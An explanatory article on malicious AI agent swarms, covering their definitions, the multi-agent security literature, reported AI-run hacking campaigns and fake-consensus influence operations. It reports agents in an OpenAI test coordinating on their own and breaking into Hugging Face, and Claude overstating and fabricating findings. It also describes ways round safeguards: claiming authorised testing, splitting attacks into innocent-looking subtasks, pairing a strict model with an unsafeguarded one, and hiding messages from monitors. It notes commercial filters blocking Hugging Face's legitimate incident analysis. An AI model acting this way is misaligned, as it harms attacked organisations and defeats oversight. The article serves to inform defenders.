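# Malicious AI agent swarms as a threat to security and democracy

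## What a malicious AI swarm is

A malicious AI swarm is a group of AI agents that work toward a shared harmful goal, divide the labour and adapt to what they encounter, with little human direction. Researchers discuss two uses: breaking into computer systems, and faking public opinion so that one operator's view looks like the view of many independent people. The best-known warning about the second use is a May 2025 preprint on the danger to democracy by Daniel Thilo Schroeder of SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, and his co-authors. The general press took up the phrase in 2026. CBS News explained it that September in *What is an "AI swarm"*, after some 1,200 agents run by the developer OpenAI had split up the work of hacking another AI company, Hugging Face.

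Engineers use the word "swarm" for any team of cooperating agents, malicious or not. For example, Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026) is a tutorial for people who want to train their own swarm. Its first worked example costs roughly $50 in computing time.

### Agents, systems of agents and botnets

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a program that connects such a model to software tools and runs it in a loop. The program gives the model a goal and a description of the available tools, such as a browser, a command line and an email account. The model writes out a next step, the program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as text for choosing the following step. The loop runs until the model outputs that the task is finished or the budget runs out. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so many agents also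 have a memory, which is a file or database where they save notes to read later.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) defines a multi-agent system as a network of two or more autonomous agents that make their own decisions, may hold information the others lack, and interact by direct messages or by changing an environment they share. In practice, the agents often have roles, such as a planner that breaks the goal into subtasks and executors that carry them out. They usually write to each other in ordinary language, which lets them handle tasks that nobody foresaw but leaves security filters with no fixed format to check. Shared memory saves effort because once one agent records that a door is locked, the others need not try it. A central planner keeps the team consistent, but the team stalls if the planner fails, so some designers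 let the agents divide the work among themselves, for instance by bidding for tasks.

A botnet is older and much simpler than an AI swarm. It consists of many hijacked computers or fake accounts that carry out fixed commands from one operator, such as sending requests to a certain address or reposting a certain message at noon. If the target blocks the requests or readers ridicule the message, nothing changes until the operator issues a new command. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that botnets and teams of human hackers already attack in groups, but notes that people can only coordinate so fast and a botnet's strategy is static. AI agents could plan, split up tasks and change course without either limit.

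Botnets are also easier to detect because their accounts behave alike. Platforms look for what they call coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which accounts pretend to be independent while working together, and they find it mostly by spotting activity too similar to be a coincidence. Agents that each write in their own style and post at their own hours would show much less of this similarity.

### The 2025 warning and its definition

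Schroeder and Jonas Kunst, a professor at BI Norwegian Business School, led the warning. *Science* published the final version on 22 January 2026 as Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*. Its twenty-two authors include the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, and Filippo Menczer, who has studied social-media bots for years. It is a four-page policy article that relies on experiments by other researchers. The article describes the harms as conditional, and in the University of British Columbia's *Swarms of coordinated AI bots can flood online communities and threaten democracy* (2026), Kunst says he and his co-authors are "not predicting outcomes". BI Norwegian Business School's *AI swarms threaten democracy* (2026) announced a "new existential threat",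 which is a much stronger claim than the article makes.

The definition in *Science* has five parts. A malicious AI swarm is a set of AI-controlled agents that

1. keeps persistent identities and a memory,
2. coordinates toward common objectives while varying its tone and content,
3. adapts in real time to engagement, to signals from the platform and to people's responses,
4. runs with minimal human oversight, and
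5. can operate across several platforms.

This definition works as a description but is awkward as a test, because it mixes what a swarm is with what it might be able to do, and "minimal" oversight is hard to measure. It also leaves unclear whether a system that met the first four conditions on a single platform would count as a swarm. In October 2026, Schroeder, Kunst and a mostly new group of co-authors revised it in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher et al., 2026), a study of the risk to African countries with Mali and Ethiopia as its cases. They wanted a definition that researchers could apply to real campaigns. In their version, a swarm consists of several AI-enabled agents whose identities or working roles last at least partly over time. The agents act on information that they share or that matters to all of them, adjust to feedback, and together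 pursue an influence objective with some operational autonomy. The revised definition no longer requires many platforms, and they add that neither scale nor AI-written content makes a swarm.

The definition has five dimensions. The right-hand column below shows how each applies to a plain botnet of fake accounts. In this field, a persona is an invented online identity with a consistent biography, style and history.

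| Dimension | Meaning | Plain botnet |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicity | There are several agents or personas, where a simple text generator is one system | Yes |
| Coordination | The agents' actions serve one campaign objective, even if each persona looks independent | Yes, by the operator's command |
| Persistence | Agents keep an identity, a memory, a history of exchanges or a role over time | Hardly: the accounts last, but have no memory |
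| Adaptation | Agents change their behaviour in response to users, platform conditions, counter-messages or events | No |
| Collective agency | The group distributes tasks, shares information, revises tactics and moves effort around with less continuous human direction | No |

All five conditions come in degrees. That is realistic, but it means two careful investigators could disagree about whether the same campaign is a swarm. The October definition is narrower than common usage in one respect, because it requires an influence objective. If it required only a harmful objective, it would apply equally well to a group of agents breaking into a network.

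### One campaign at four levels

Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues also divide AI-enabled influence operations (organised attempts to shape opinion or behaviour through deception) into four levels. An invented example shows how the levels differ. A mining company wants a regional council to reject a water-protection zone, so it pays a consultant to make local opposition look large before the vote in six weeks.

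At the lowest level, AI-assisted content production, the consultant uses a language model only to write text quickly. It drafts forty complaints, each in a different voice, and translates half of them into the region's second language. She still picks the argument, opens the accounts, posts the complaints, reads the replies and decides what to do about them.

The next stage is coordinated synthetic personas. The consultant now has thirty, including a retired angler, a nurse and a shopkeeper, and software stores each one's biography and past posts to keep its new posts consistent with them. She types less but makes as many decisions as before. She sets the week's message, chooses which persona delivers it in which group, and drops lines that get little response.

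At the third level, adaptive multi-agent campaigning, the consultant sets the aim and a few limits, then leaves the daily running of the campaign to the agents. One agent tracks reactions and the others post as the personas. Members of the angling group scoff at a claim about lost jobs but repeat a complaint about licence fees, so the agents switch to fees there without being told to and keep the jobs argument for the business forum. The consultant reads a summary twice a week and can correct or stop the campaign.

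The top level is the goal-revising malicious swarm, whose agents change the intermediate aims as well as the tactics. If the councillors' public statements indicate that the vote is lost, the agents give up on winning it, aim for a postponement instead, and move a dozen personas from the jobs argument to casting doubt on the hydrologist's report. The consultant chose only the final goal of preventing a protection zone, and she may learn about the attack on the report afterwards.

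The paper uses the word "swarm" only for the top level of this ladder, which it treats as speculative, yet a campaign at the third level already meets every condition in its definition. Counting from the third level seems better, and it fits the paper's remark that the threshold lies in agents that respond to changing conditions and sustain a strategy together. That threshold is hard to apply from outside, because thirty personas that change their argument look the same to the anglers whether a person or a program made the change. To tell the second level from the third, an investigator would need the operator's files or other evidence of how the campaign ran.

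No definition of a swarm covers any amount of AI-written political text on its own, fake accounts that repost centrally written messages on a schedule (a botnet), or people who use generative AI to run many accounts (an AI-assisted influence operation). Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect such mixed operations to arrive before autonomous ones, because local people bring trusted accounts, cultural knowledge and political judgement. They see no clear evidence yet of fully autonomous swarms conducting influence operations at scale. In a mixed operation, some accounts may belong to real citizens who pass on AI-written lines under their own names, which makes it harder to distinguish a campaign from a movement.

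### How security researchers use the term

Security researchers had approached the subject slightly earlier and in a different way. In a report published by the Cooperative AI Foundation in February 2025, Hammond and colleagues sort the dangers of interacting AI agents into three types of failure (miscoordination, conflict and collusion) and seven factors that make failure more likely. One of these factors is multi-agent security, under which they list six risks: swarm attacks, heterogeneous attacks, social engineering at scale, vulnerable AI agents, cascading security failures and undetectable threats.

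They define swarm attacks only by example. In a distributed denial-of-service attack, thousands of weak machines flood a server that no single machine could overwhelm. In "brigading", a crowd of bots or people votes down a post to bury it. In an inference attack, many agents with limited access each collect a harmless-looking fragment, and the fragments together reveal something secret. All three attacks depend on having many participants. Current versions use fairly crude bots, and the worry is that agents able to adapt and search together for weak points would make the attacks more powerful.

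A heterogeneous attack depends on differences in ability, and two agents can be enough. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Jones and others, who paired Claude 3 Opus, a capable model with strict safeguards, with a weaker Llama 2 model whose safeguards no longer worked. The strong model handled the difficult but innocent-looking subtasks, and the weak one handled the parts the strong model would refuse. When asked to produce vulnerable code, each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, while the pair succeeded 43% of the time. Both models are now old, but the result still matters for testing because a safety check on each model separately would have missed it.

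Social engineering at scale differs from both because it targets people. Coordinated agents could send tailored phishing or manipulative messages to large numbers of people and adjust to their replies. Hammond and colleagues suggest that many subtle contacts with seemingly independent agents might persuade someone when a single agent would not, and that dividing the work among specialised agents could hide it from security tools. The categories overlap. The mining consultant's campaign at the third level is social engineering by a swarm. It would also be a heterogeneous attack if she used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the maker's supervision, for the smears and a stronger commercial model for the rest.

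The other risks on the list concern what happens to agents and networks. Vulnerable AI agents act for a person or firm, but an attacker can trick them into leaking secrets or doing something their owner would not want. A cascading security failure spreads from one compromised component to others, as a computer worm does. Undetectable threats include messages that agents hide inside ordinary-looking text, so a monitor can read every word and still miss the coordination.

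Christian Schroeder de Witt, who leads a laboratory at the University of Oxford, is easily confused with Daniel Thilo Schroeder because both published papers on the dangers of cooperating AI agents in May 2025. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, in a paper they have since revised, present multi-agent security as a separate field, which they trace to a workshop at the 2023 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. They define it as the study of security challenges in systems of interacting agents, above all threats that the interaction creates or worsens. The field also covers defences, the losses in performance and coordination that defences cause, the design of safer protocols, and agents' interactions with people and institutions. Their central claim is that agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system. Schroeder de Witt also co-authored the Hammond report, and the two publications'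 accounts of swarm attacks share most of their examples, so neither independently confirms the other.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues say they take an "anticipatory posture", describing threats that the structure of multi-agent systems makes possible but that few people have yet observed. They do so for a practical reason: engineers are still deciding how agents will identify themselves and talk to each other, and a safeguard is easier to build in now than to add later. But their list doesn't show how often each threat occurs, so readers can't use it to judge whether swarm attacks deserve more money than, say, leaks of private data between agents.

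They also point out that a swarm can do damage with no adversary behind it, for example when a coordinating agent pursuing a legitimate goal directs others to take disruptive actions. The OpenAI agents come close to this. OpenAI had set them to work independently on a security test, but they found one another, exchanged messages and assigned jobs, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) proposes the name "unruly swarms" for populations of agents whose interactions produce behaviour that stays unpredictable even if each agent is aligned separately. The remedy depends on where the harmful behaviour came from. If a person ordered it, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues would look first to controls on who may use the system, but if it grew out of training, the developer has to redesign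 the rewards or monitor what the agents have learned.

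## Swarms that attack computer systems

To break into a computer network and steal data, attackers have to find the machines the target exposes to the internet, test them for weaknesses, get in through one, explore the network and copy anything valuable. Few people can do this, so criminal groups have had to choose their targets with some care. Most of what a swarm adds to an attack comes from the operator's ability to start another copy of an AI agent in seconds, paying only for the computing.

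### What numbers add

The simplest advantage of a swarm is that it lets an attacker try more targets. Fortune's *AI has made hacking cheap. That changes everything for business* (January 2026) argued that every exposed system is worth trying once an agent can test it for a few dollars. Suppose each attempt has an 8% chance of success, independent of the others. If the attacker tries 50 targets, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.92^50, or about 1.5%. The attacker therefore has about a 98.5% chance of getting into at least one target, and gets into four on average. Nine targets are enough to make at least one success more likely than not.

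This result depends heavily on the assumption that the attacks succeed or fail independently. If all 50 targets run the same software and can be breached only through the same flaw, the chance of at least one breach drops back to 8%, but a successful attacker would breach all 50 at once. Real targets lie somewhere between these two cases. Each target still faces an 8% chance of being breached when attacked, even if the attacker is almost certain to breach at least one of the 50. But a small firm that attackers would once have ignored is now more likely to be attacked.

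Agents can also divide the work and share what they find. Cairn, an open-source program that several criminals have used, does this with a shared board. Snorre (2026) explains in *Inside Cairn*, a report for the security company NorForge, that each task is a "project" with a starting point and a goal. Agents post what they discover to the project's board, where every other agent on the project can read it and the human operator can add hints.

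Security tools are good at detecting a single source that does too much, such as one address that fails to log in a thousand times. A swarm can avoid this kind of detection by dividing the same activity among many agents, accounts and hours, until each share looks like an ordinary user's mistake.

A swarm can also do the opposite and overwhelm the defenders with alerts. Security software raises an alert when it detects something unusual, and a person then has to review it. For example, a team that can review 40 alerts a day and normally receives 30 would fall behind by 190 a day if a swarm added 200. After a week, 1,330 alerts would be waiting, which is more than a month's work. If the team picked alerts at random from each day's arrivals, it would have about a 17% chance of reviewing a genuine one that day. This assumes that every alert takes equally long to review and that nobody realises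 the 200 have a common cause, though a good analyst might. An attacker can't get the full benefit of both tactics, because a team that receives 200 extra alerts knows that something is going on.

### Safe agents, unsafe systems

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that security is "non-compositional", meaning that agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system. In a hypothetical example, a hospital runs two agents that have each passed their safety tests. One is allowed to read patient records but can't send anything outside the building, and the other is allowed to email suppliers but can't open the records. Both can use the staff calendar. If the first agent writes a diagnosis into an appointment note and the second emails the week's calendar to a supplier, the diagnosis leaves the hospital without either agent exceeding its permissions. Testing the agents one at a time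 wouldn't find this leak, because it depends on both agents using the calendar.

The paper gives several reasons why groups behave differently from their members. Agents hold different information, small disturbances grow as they pass through a network, a group can act as an agent in its own right, and the shared memory that lets agents coordinate can also be attacked. Security engineers knew long before AI agents that connecting two secure programs can create an insecure system, but they could usually list and check the connections. Agents that write to each other in ordinary language make new connections as they go, so there is no complete list to check.

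An attacker can get past a safety filter that judges one request at a time by splitting the attack into requests that each look like maintenance.

### Four campaigns with hostile operators

The operators worked this way in the first well-documented case, which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, disclosed in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Three more campaigns with published figures followed in 2026. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports the findings of Dream, an Israeli security company, on one of them. Reuters and NorForge made the Cairn attacks public in October, and *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) gives the totals. The last case involves another open-source tool, CyberStrikeAI. TrendAI, the business division of the security company Trend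 Micro, reported it in Japanese in *ARTEXだけではない* ("Not only ARTEX", 2026). In the table, a dash marks a missing figure.

| Campaign | Agents | Targets | Successes | Cost | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude Code, 2025 | — | About 30 organisations | "A handful" | — | Chose the targets and made perhaps four to six key decisions per campaign |
| Taiwanese government, July 2026 | Up to 8 at once | Government systems, then suppliers and energy companies | 85 accounts, over 2,500 personnel records | — | Chose the target, built and tuned the system, did some of the hacking by hand |
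| Cairn, from September 2026 | — | Over 1,200 shopping sites | About 100 | About $5,000 | Set the objectives and could add hints |
| CyberStrikeAI, October 2026 | 44 | At least 19 organisations | — | — | Ran the platform |

In the 2025 campaign, the operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. One instance of Claude then split each attack into small technical jobs, such as checking whether a password worked, and gave them to sub-agents. Each job looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, the agents worked for one to four hours and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. People still approved the move from surveying targets to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords and the choice of what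 to take.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. In its shorter announcement, Anthropic first gave the speed as thousands of requests per second, but a day later it corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Anthropic is the only source for this case. It could see only what happened on its own service, and it named no victims.

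By July 2026, at least one group seems to have found a way to catch these errors. In the Taiwanese case, separate agents rechecked each finding before the system treated it as confirmed. According to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026), a finding had to survive six rounds of checks, and the system rejected seven false positives. Such cross-checking is an advantage of using several agents. When one approach failed, the agents searched published security research for others and focused on whatever looked most promising. None of the reported break-ins needed a previously unknown kind of weakness. The agents found exposed test pages and passwords that anyone could guess from employee numbers.

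Accounts differ on how autonomous the campaign was. SecureWorld called it "fully autonomous" in a headline, while Dream called it "near-autonomous", as quoted in CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs described a mix of manual work and agent-assisted attacks, according to Blanchard and Satter (2026), in *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*. The security researcher Cris Thomas told them, "There's still a human in there somewhere." The ministry's account is the most credible of these because the ministry investigated the affected systems and had no product to sell. It also warned that agents make attacks faster, cheaper and easier to scale up, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026).

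The ministry confirmed the attack but not the numbers, which come only from Dream. Dream declined to share its data with Reuters. It reconstructed the operation from 1,395 files that the attackers' system generated along the way. An outside check would be useful, because Claude had often overstated its successes a year earlier. The accounts differ on what happened at a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. Lagonsin writes that the operation "moved into" them, but in the passage CyberScoop quotes, Dream says only that the agents scanned them for weaknesses.

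### What a $50 break-in buys

The Cairn campaign is the only one of the four with a reported cost. The operator spent $5,000 on tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill, for a combination of DeepSeek's models and Claude Code. The campaign targeted 1,200 sites and breached 100, which is the success rate of about 8% used in the example above. That works out to about $4 per attempt, or $50 per breach with failures included. The $5,000 doesn't cover the servers, the operator's time or the work of building the automated pipeline that seems to have fed in the targets.

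The $50 figure also leaves out what the attacker got. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Man Hires Swarm of AI Agents to Go on Epic Hacking Spree*, reports what three of the victims told Reuters. The tractor maker Deere said it had taken remedial action and saw no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the site in question held no sensitive data, and the engine maker Cummins was still investigating a site run by a contractor. At least one Cairn user did steal credit card details. So $50 is the price of getting into a website, and that access can be worth a great deal or nothing. The companies' replies also confirm, from outside the security industry, that at least some of the break-ins happened, though the totals still come from NorForge's research.

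Cairn's design suggests that a campaign against 1,200 sites is closer to many small teams working side by side than to one giant swarm. Each project has its own board, so agents share what they learn about a target with the others working on that target. Any information that passes between teams probably goes through the operator's own software.

Snorre found the campaign because its operator had left the control panels open on the internet. More than 20 such panels looked malicious, and 14 of them, with over 1,100 projects, apparently belonged to one Chinese-speaking group. At least three groups have misused the program, according to *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (Arghire, 2026). All the activity Snorre saw appeared to be about money, but he assumes that state hackers know how to secure their panels, so he may have missed them. Dream worked from an archive it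 found online and TrendAI from exposed servers, so three of the four cases are known because somebody was careless, and the number of more careful operators is unknown.

TrendAI's evidence on CyberStrikeAI is more limited than the system's 44 agents might suggest. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reports "validation activity" against at least 19 organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan. This means that the system tested whether weaknesses were real, not that it broke into all of these organisations. TrendAI examined two other operations against Japanese targets at the same time. In one, a person led the attack and used a language model to plan and to build tools. In the other, AI only helped to write the tools. So only one of the three cases, all picked for their use of AI, was a multi-agent attack. TrendAI says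 that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors", but that attackers can now try thousands at once.

Some evidence from outside the vendors suggests that this has become common in Japan. eSecurity Planet's *ARTEX AI Tool Linked to Cyberattacks on Japanese Companies* (2026) describes another tool, ARTEX, found on servers that targeted Japanese companies, and reports that eight firms disclosed breaches. In November, The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026) reported that investigators had found around 1,000 suspicious servers since October. JPCERT/CC, Japan's coordination centre for computer emergencies, was tracking 600 to 700 of them. Most hosted tools like ARTEX, which search for weaknesses and steal configuration files. The presence of such a tool on a server is a sign of intent to attack, but it is weak evidence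 of how many attacks succeeded.

It is unclear how much skill these attacks require. Snorre told Reuters that some of the Cairn agents' solutions were well beyond a beginner, and Dream stresses how much tuning the Taiwanese operation needed. But BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* describes a young man in Ethiopia who contributed little besides the prompts. Perhaps a novice can now do what used to take a competent hacker, while a campaign against a government still needs an expert to set it up. The attacks were also limited in duration, with the Taiwanese operation lasting about four days and the Cairn campaign a few weeks. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, published in March 2026, judged that AI systems able to run a campaign for months were a matter of years away if past progress continued.

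### The Hugging Face intrusion from the victim's side

The fullest account by a victim is Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, and in July 2026 the agents from OpenAI's test, which had no hostile operator, got into part of its internal systems. An independent review by METR, an institute that evaluates AI models, estimated that roughly 700 of them took part in the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), and OpenAI called the figure accurate. When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, it knew only that an autonomous system was behind the intrusion.

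The agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, the passwords and keys that programs use to identify themselves. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. The company uses a language model to sort its constant stream of security signals, and this system raised the alarm when several signals that looked related pointed to a break-in.

Working out what had happened was harder because the log held more than 17,000 events, some of them decoys. Hugging Face ran its own analysis agents on the full log, and they rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days.

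Hugging Face had first sent the log to leading models through their makers' commercial services, but the safety filters blocked the requests. Investigators have to submit real attack commands to find out what they did, and the filters couldn't tell these requests from an attacker's. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from going to an outside firm. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test such a model before an incident.

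### Triage and patching

Sorting alerts by machine, as Hugging Face did, directly reduces the team's overload. With 230 alerts a day and a team that can handle 40, the software has to resolve the other 190, or about 83%, without human help. It could do much of this by grouping alerts that have a common cause. But it might close an alert about a real attack, and a swarm that adapts to feedback could learn what the software tends to ignore. Hugging Face still involves people in its response, and after the intrusion it changed its system so that a serious signal reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week.

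Automated patching aims to remove weaknesses before an attacker finds them. A model searches a program's code for flaws, writes a correction and tests that the program still works. BGR notes that by April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos had found thousands of flaws in widely used browsers and operating systems. But finding a flaw does not protect a machine until someone has written, checked and installed a correction, and an organisation can take a long time to install it on every affected machine. Until then, attackers can use a published correction to locate the flaw.

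Patching would have done little for the Taiwanese agencies, because their problems were guessable passwords and test pages that someone had forgotten to remove. Defenders could, however, use agents to search their own networks for the same weaknesses. In SecureWorld's article, Trey Ford of the security company Bugcrowd argues that attacks have become far cheaper while the cost of defence "hasn't moved at all". That seems too pessimistic, since Hugging Face cut days of analysis to hours. Still, an attacker can fail many times and needs only one way in, while a defender has to check every possible way in without breaking anything that people use.

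### Do open-weight models help attackers or defenders more?

The Hugging Face case has become part of a larger dispute over open-weight models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that cheap and powerful open-weight models could lead to widespread and devastating cyberattacks, and has said that governments may need to restrict them. Others reply that open models benefit defenders more, and Forlini gives Hugging Face's switch to GLM-5.2 as their example. Both sides have a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Hugging Face's business depends on open ones.

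The evidence about attackers partly supports Amodei. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that open-weight models are approaching the hacking abilities of the leading closed ones, and attackers can run them outside any service that could monitor their use. Center for AI Safety's *AI is assisting cyberattacks* cites a Bloomberg report that Chinese state hackers who use AI now launch more than twice as many attacks as before. Taiwanese researchers found that these groups mostly use DeepSeek, which is cheap and refuses fewer requests. But some of them have also used Claude Code and ChatGPT successfully, as did the operators in the 2025 espionage campaign and the Cairn attacks, so closed models don't keep attackers out. In 2025, attackers got past the safeguards by claiming that they were doing authorised testing.

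Open models are more than an emergency fallback for defenders. PentesterLab (2026) reports that the security firm Winfunc used GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 to find six flaws in NGINX, a program that runs a large share of the world's websites. An attacker could have found the same flaws with the same models, so the example also shows how open models can help attackers.

A company that runs a closed service, however, has a record of who used it and can stop them. Anthropic noticed the 2025 campaign, banned the accounts as it identified them and warned the victims, which no one could have done if the model had been running on the attackers' own machines. A company could also address the defenders' complaint by giving verified security teams access to a model with fewer restrictions, whereas nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. On this evidence, open weights probably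 help attackers somewhat more than defenders, at least where defenders can get such access. That is a reason for care with the next, more capable release, but not for defenders to avoid the open models that attackers already have.

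## How a swarm can fake public agreement

Synthetic consensus is the false appearance that many independent people agree. It is the first harm to democracy that Schroeder and colleagues describe in *Science*. Each statement in such a campaign may be true, or a matter of taste, but the campaign misleads people about how many others hold the view.

### How the campaign would run

A swarm would first find out which communities exist on a platform, who talks to whom, what members believe, and how they write. Agents would then join those communities as personas, using their memory to resume old conversations. The personas make the same point in different words and like each other's posts, which can lead the platform to show the posts to more people. If the agents do this in groups that normally disagree, the view seems to have support on all sides. They can also stay for months, chatting about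 other things until the subject comes up.

The agents measure which versions of a message get the most replies and reposts, and drop the others. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that a swarm with enough feedback could run "millions of micro-A/B tests", each comparing two versions on similar audiences. A swarm could have enough computing power for this, but probably not enough viewers. If 5% of viewers react to one version and 6% to the other, the swarm would have to show each version to about 8,000 people to detect the difference reliably by the usual statistical standards. A million such tests would take about 16 billion views. In a local group, agents could only learn which messages do much better than others.

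The campaign works if people treat apparent agreement as evidence, and studies suggest they do. In Solomon Asch's experiment, people answered an easy visual question after everyone around them had given the same wrong answer. On average they went along with the group in 37% of trials, according to *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AI systems. *Conformity in numbers* describes the same effect outside the laboratory. In a 2008 study of energy use in San Marcos, California, researchers told households that 77% of residents often used fans instead of air conditioning. This message worked better than appeals to save money or protect the environment.

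### Two calculations

Suppose 80 of the 200 people in an online group, or 40%, support a proposal. If an operator adds 100 personas that all support it, 180 of 300 accounts are in favour, or 60%. The minority now looks like a comfortable majority, although no real member has changed their mind. Adding 41 personas would have been enough for a bare majority.

A swarm can need even fewer personas, because members see only the posts, and many members may never post. If only 20 of the 200 members write about the proposal and 8 of those are in favour, ten personas produce the same rise from 40% to 60%. The method quickly becomes impractical in a large population. In a community of 200,000 where everyone posts, a thousand personas would raise support only from 40% to 40.3%. The easiest targets are therefore small groups and topics that few people post about.

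The second calculation concerns how much a crowd's opinion is worth as evidence. Averaging many people's estimates works well because their errors partly cancel out, but this requires the errors to be independent. Suppose n people estimate something, each with an error of variance σ², and the errors of any two people have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is then σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. For m fully independent people it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people the crowd is worth:

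m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation (ρ) of 0.1, 1,000 voices count as 1,000/100.9, or about 10, independent voices. A hundred such voices already count as about 9, and adding more can't raise the total above 1/ρ, which is 10 here.

People in real crowds also make correlated errors, because they read the same news and talk to each other. A swarm makes the problem worse because one operator chooses the conclusion for all the personas. Their correlation is close to 1, so a thousand personas provide about as much evidence as one person. Varying their wording only hides the correlation from readers, who may believe they are seeing hundreds of separate judgements. This calculation suits factual questions, such as whether a river is polluted. When the question is what residents want, the swarm does harm directly by inflating the number of people who appear to hold a view.

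### Experiments on groups

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a determined minority can change what a group does, which matters here because a swarm may be able to make a minority look larger. The experiment involved 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs, and both partners typed a name for a pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost some if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then introduced confederates who always used a different one.

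The result depended sharply on the number of confederates. In the five groups where they made up less than 25%, an average of only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five with 25% or more, most of the group switched. One pair of groups differed by a single confederate, and only the group with the extra confederate switched.

The 25% threshold may not hold in the group of 200, where 67 personas would make up a quarter of the accounts. The people in the experiment had no reason to prefer one name to another, and they lost money whenever they failed to match. Someone who opposes a proposal has a reason to keep opposing it and loses no money by disagreeing with strangers. Centola and colleagues say that 25% is not a universal figure and that emotional attachment to a norm would add resistance.

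Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran a similar game with language models in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, which *Science Advances* published in 2025. Agents, usually in groups of 24, chose letters of the alphabet, scored points for matching and remembered their last few rounds. The groups came to agree on a letter without central direction. The share of committed agents needed to overturn that agreement ranged from 2% with one Llama 3 model (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% with an older Llama 2 model. This share also depended on the letter, because the groups developed preferences that the agents didn't show individually.

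This experiment had no human subjects and used models that are now old, so it provides little evidence about how a swarm would affect people. Schroeder and colleagues cite it when they warn that groups of agents might abandon the rules their designers gave them. If so, an operator's own personas could also drift away from the campaign's message.

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with groups of people and AI agents. Over 40 rounds, randomly paired players described the same abstract shape and saw each other's descriptions. The researchers varied the share of AI agents and measured how similar the final descriptions were. Groups made up only of people scored 0.695 on this measure.

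When agents made up an eighth of the group, agreement rose by 8%, and the group mostly kept to human ways of describing the shape. Agreement fell by 23% when agents made up a third of the group, and by 14.5% when they made up half. At three quarters it recovered to 0.725, but the agents had supplied all the concepts. Those groups settled on lists of triangles and squares, while groups with few agents settled on comparisons to things like a sitting rabbit. The players didn't know who was AI and were slow to copy partners they suspected, but they became less reluctant as the agents' wording became the norm.

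The hundred personas added to the group of 200 would also make up a third of the accounts, the share at which agreement fell most in this experiment. Agents that the researchers had told to stick to their own descriptions reduced agreement by a further 9.6%, though they gained influence over the concepts the group used. So a swarm that holds to its position might split a group more easily than unite it, which could still suit an operator who wants a community to stop functioning. The comparison is loose, since the agents had no campaign to run and people have little stake in how a shape is described.

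Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing an actual swarm in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*. They built a simulated social network of 50 AI agents. Ten were told to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, while 40 played ordinary users, half of them sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed. The researchers ran the simulation three times under each of three conditions. In the first, the campaigners knew only the goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were, and in the third, they met regularly to agree on a strategy.

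Knowing who their teammates were helped the campaigners almost as much as planning together. The share of their reposts that went to one another rose from 82% to 96% when they knew their teammates, and was 94% when they planned together. Ordinary agents reposted each campaign post 0.75 times on average when the campaigners didn't know their teammates, 1.02 times when they did, and 1.19 times when they planned together. Ordinary agents didn't comment on the posts more often, and the audience didn't become more diverse.

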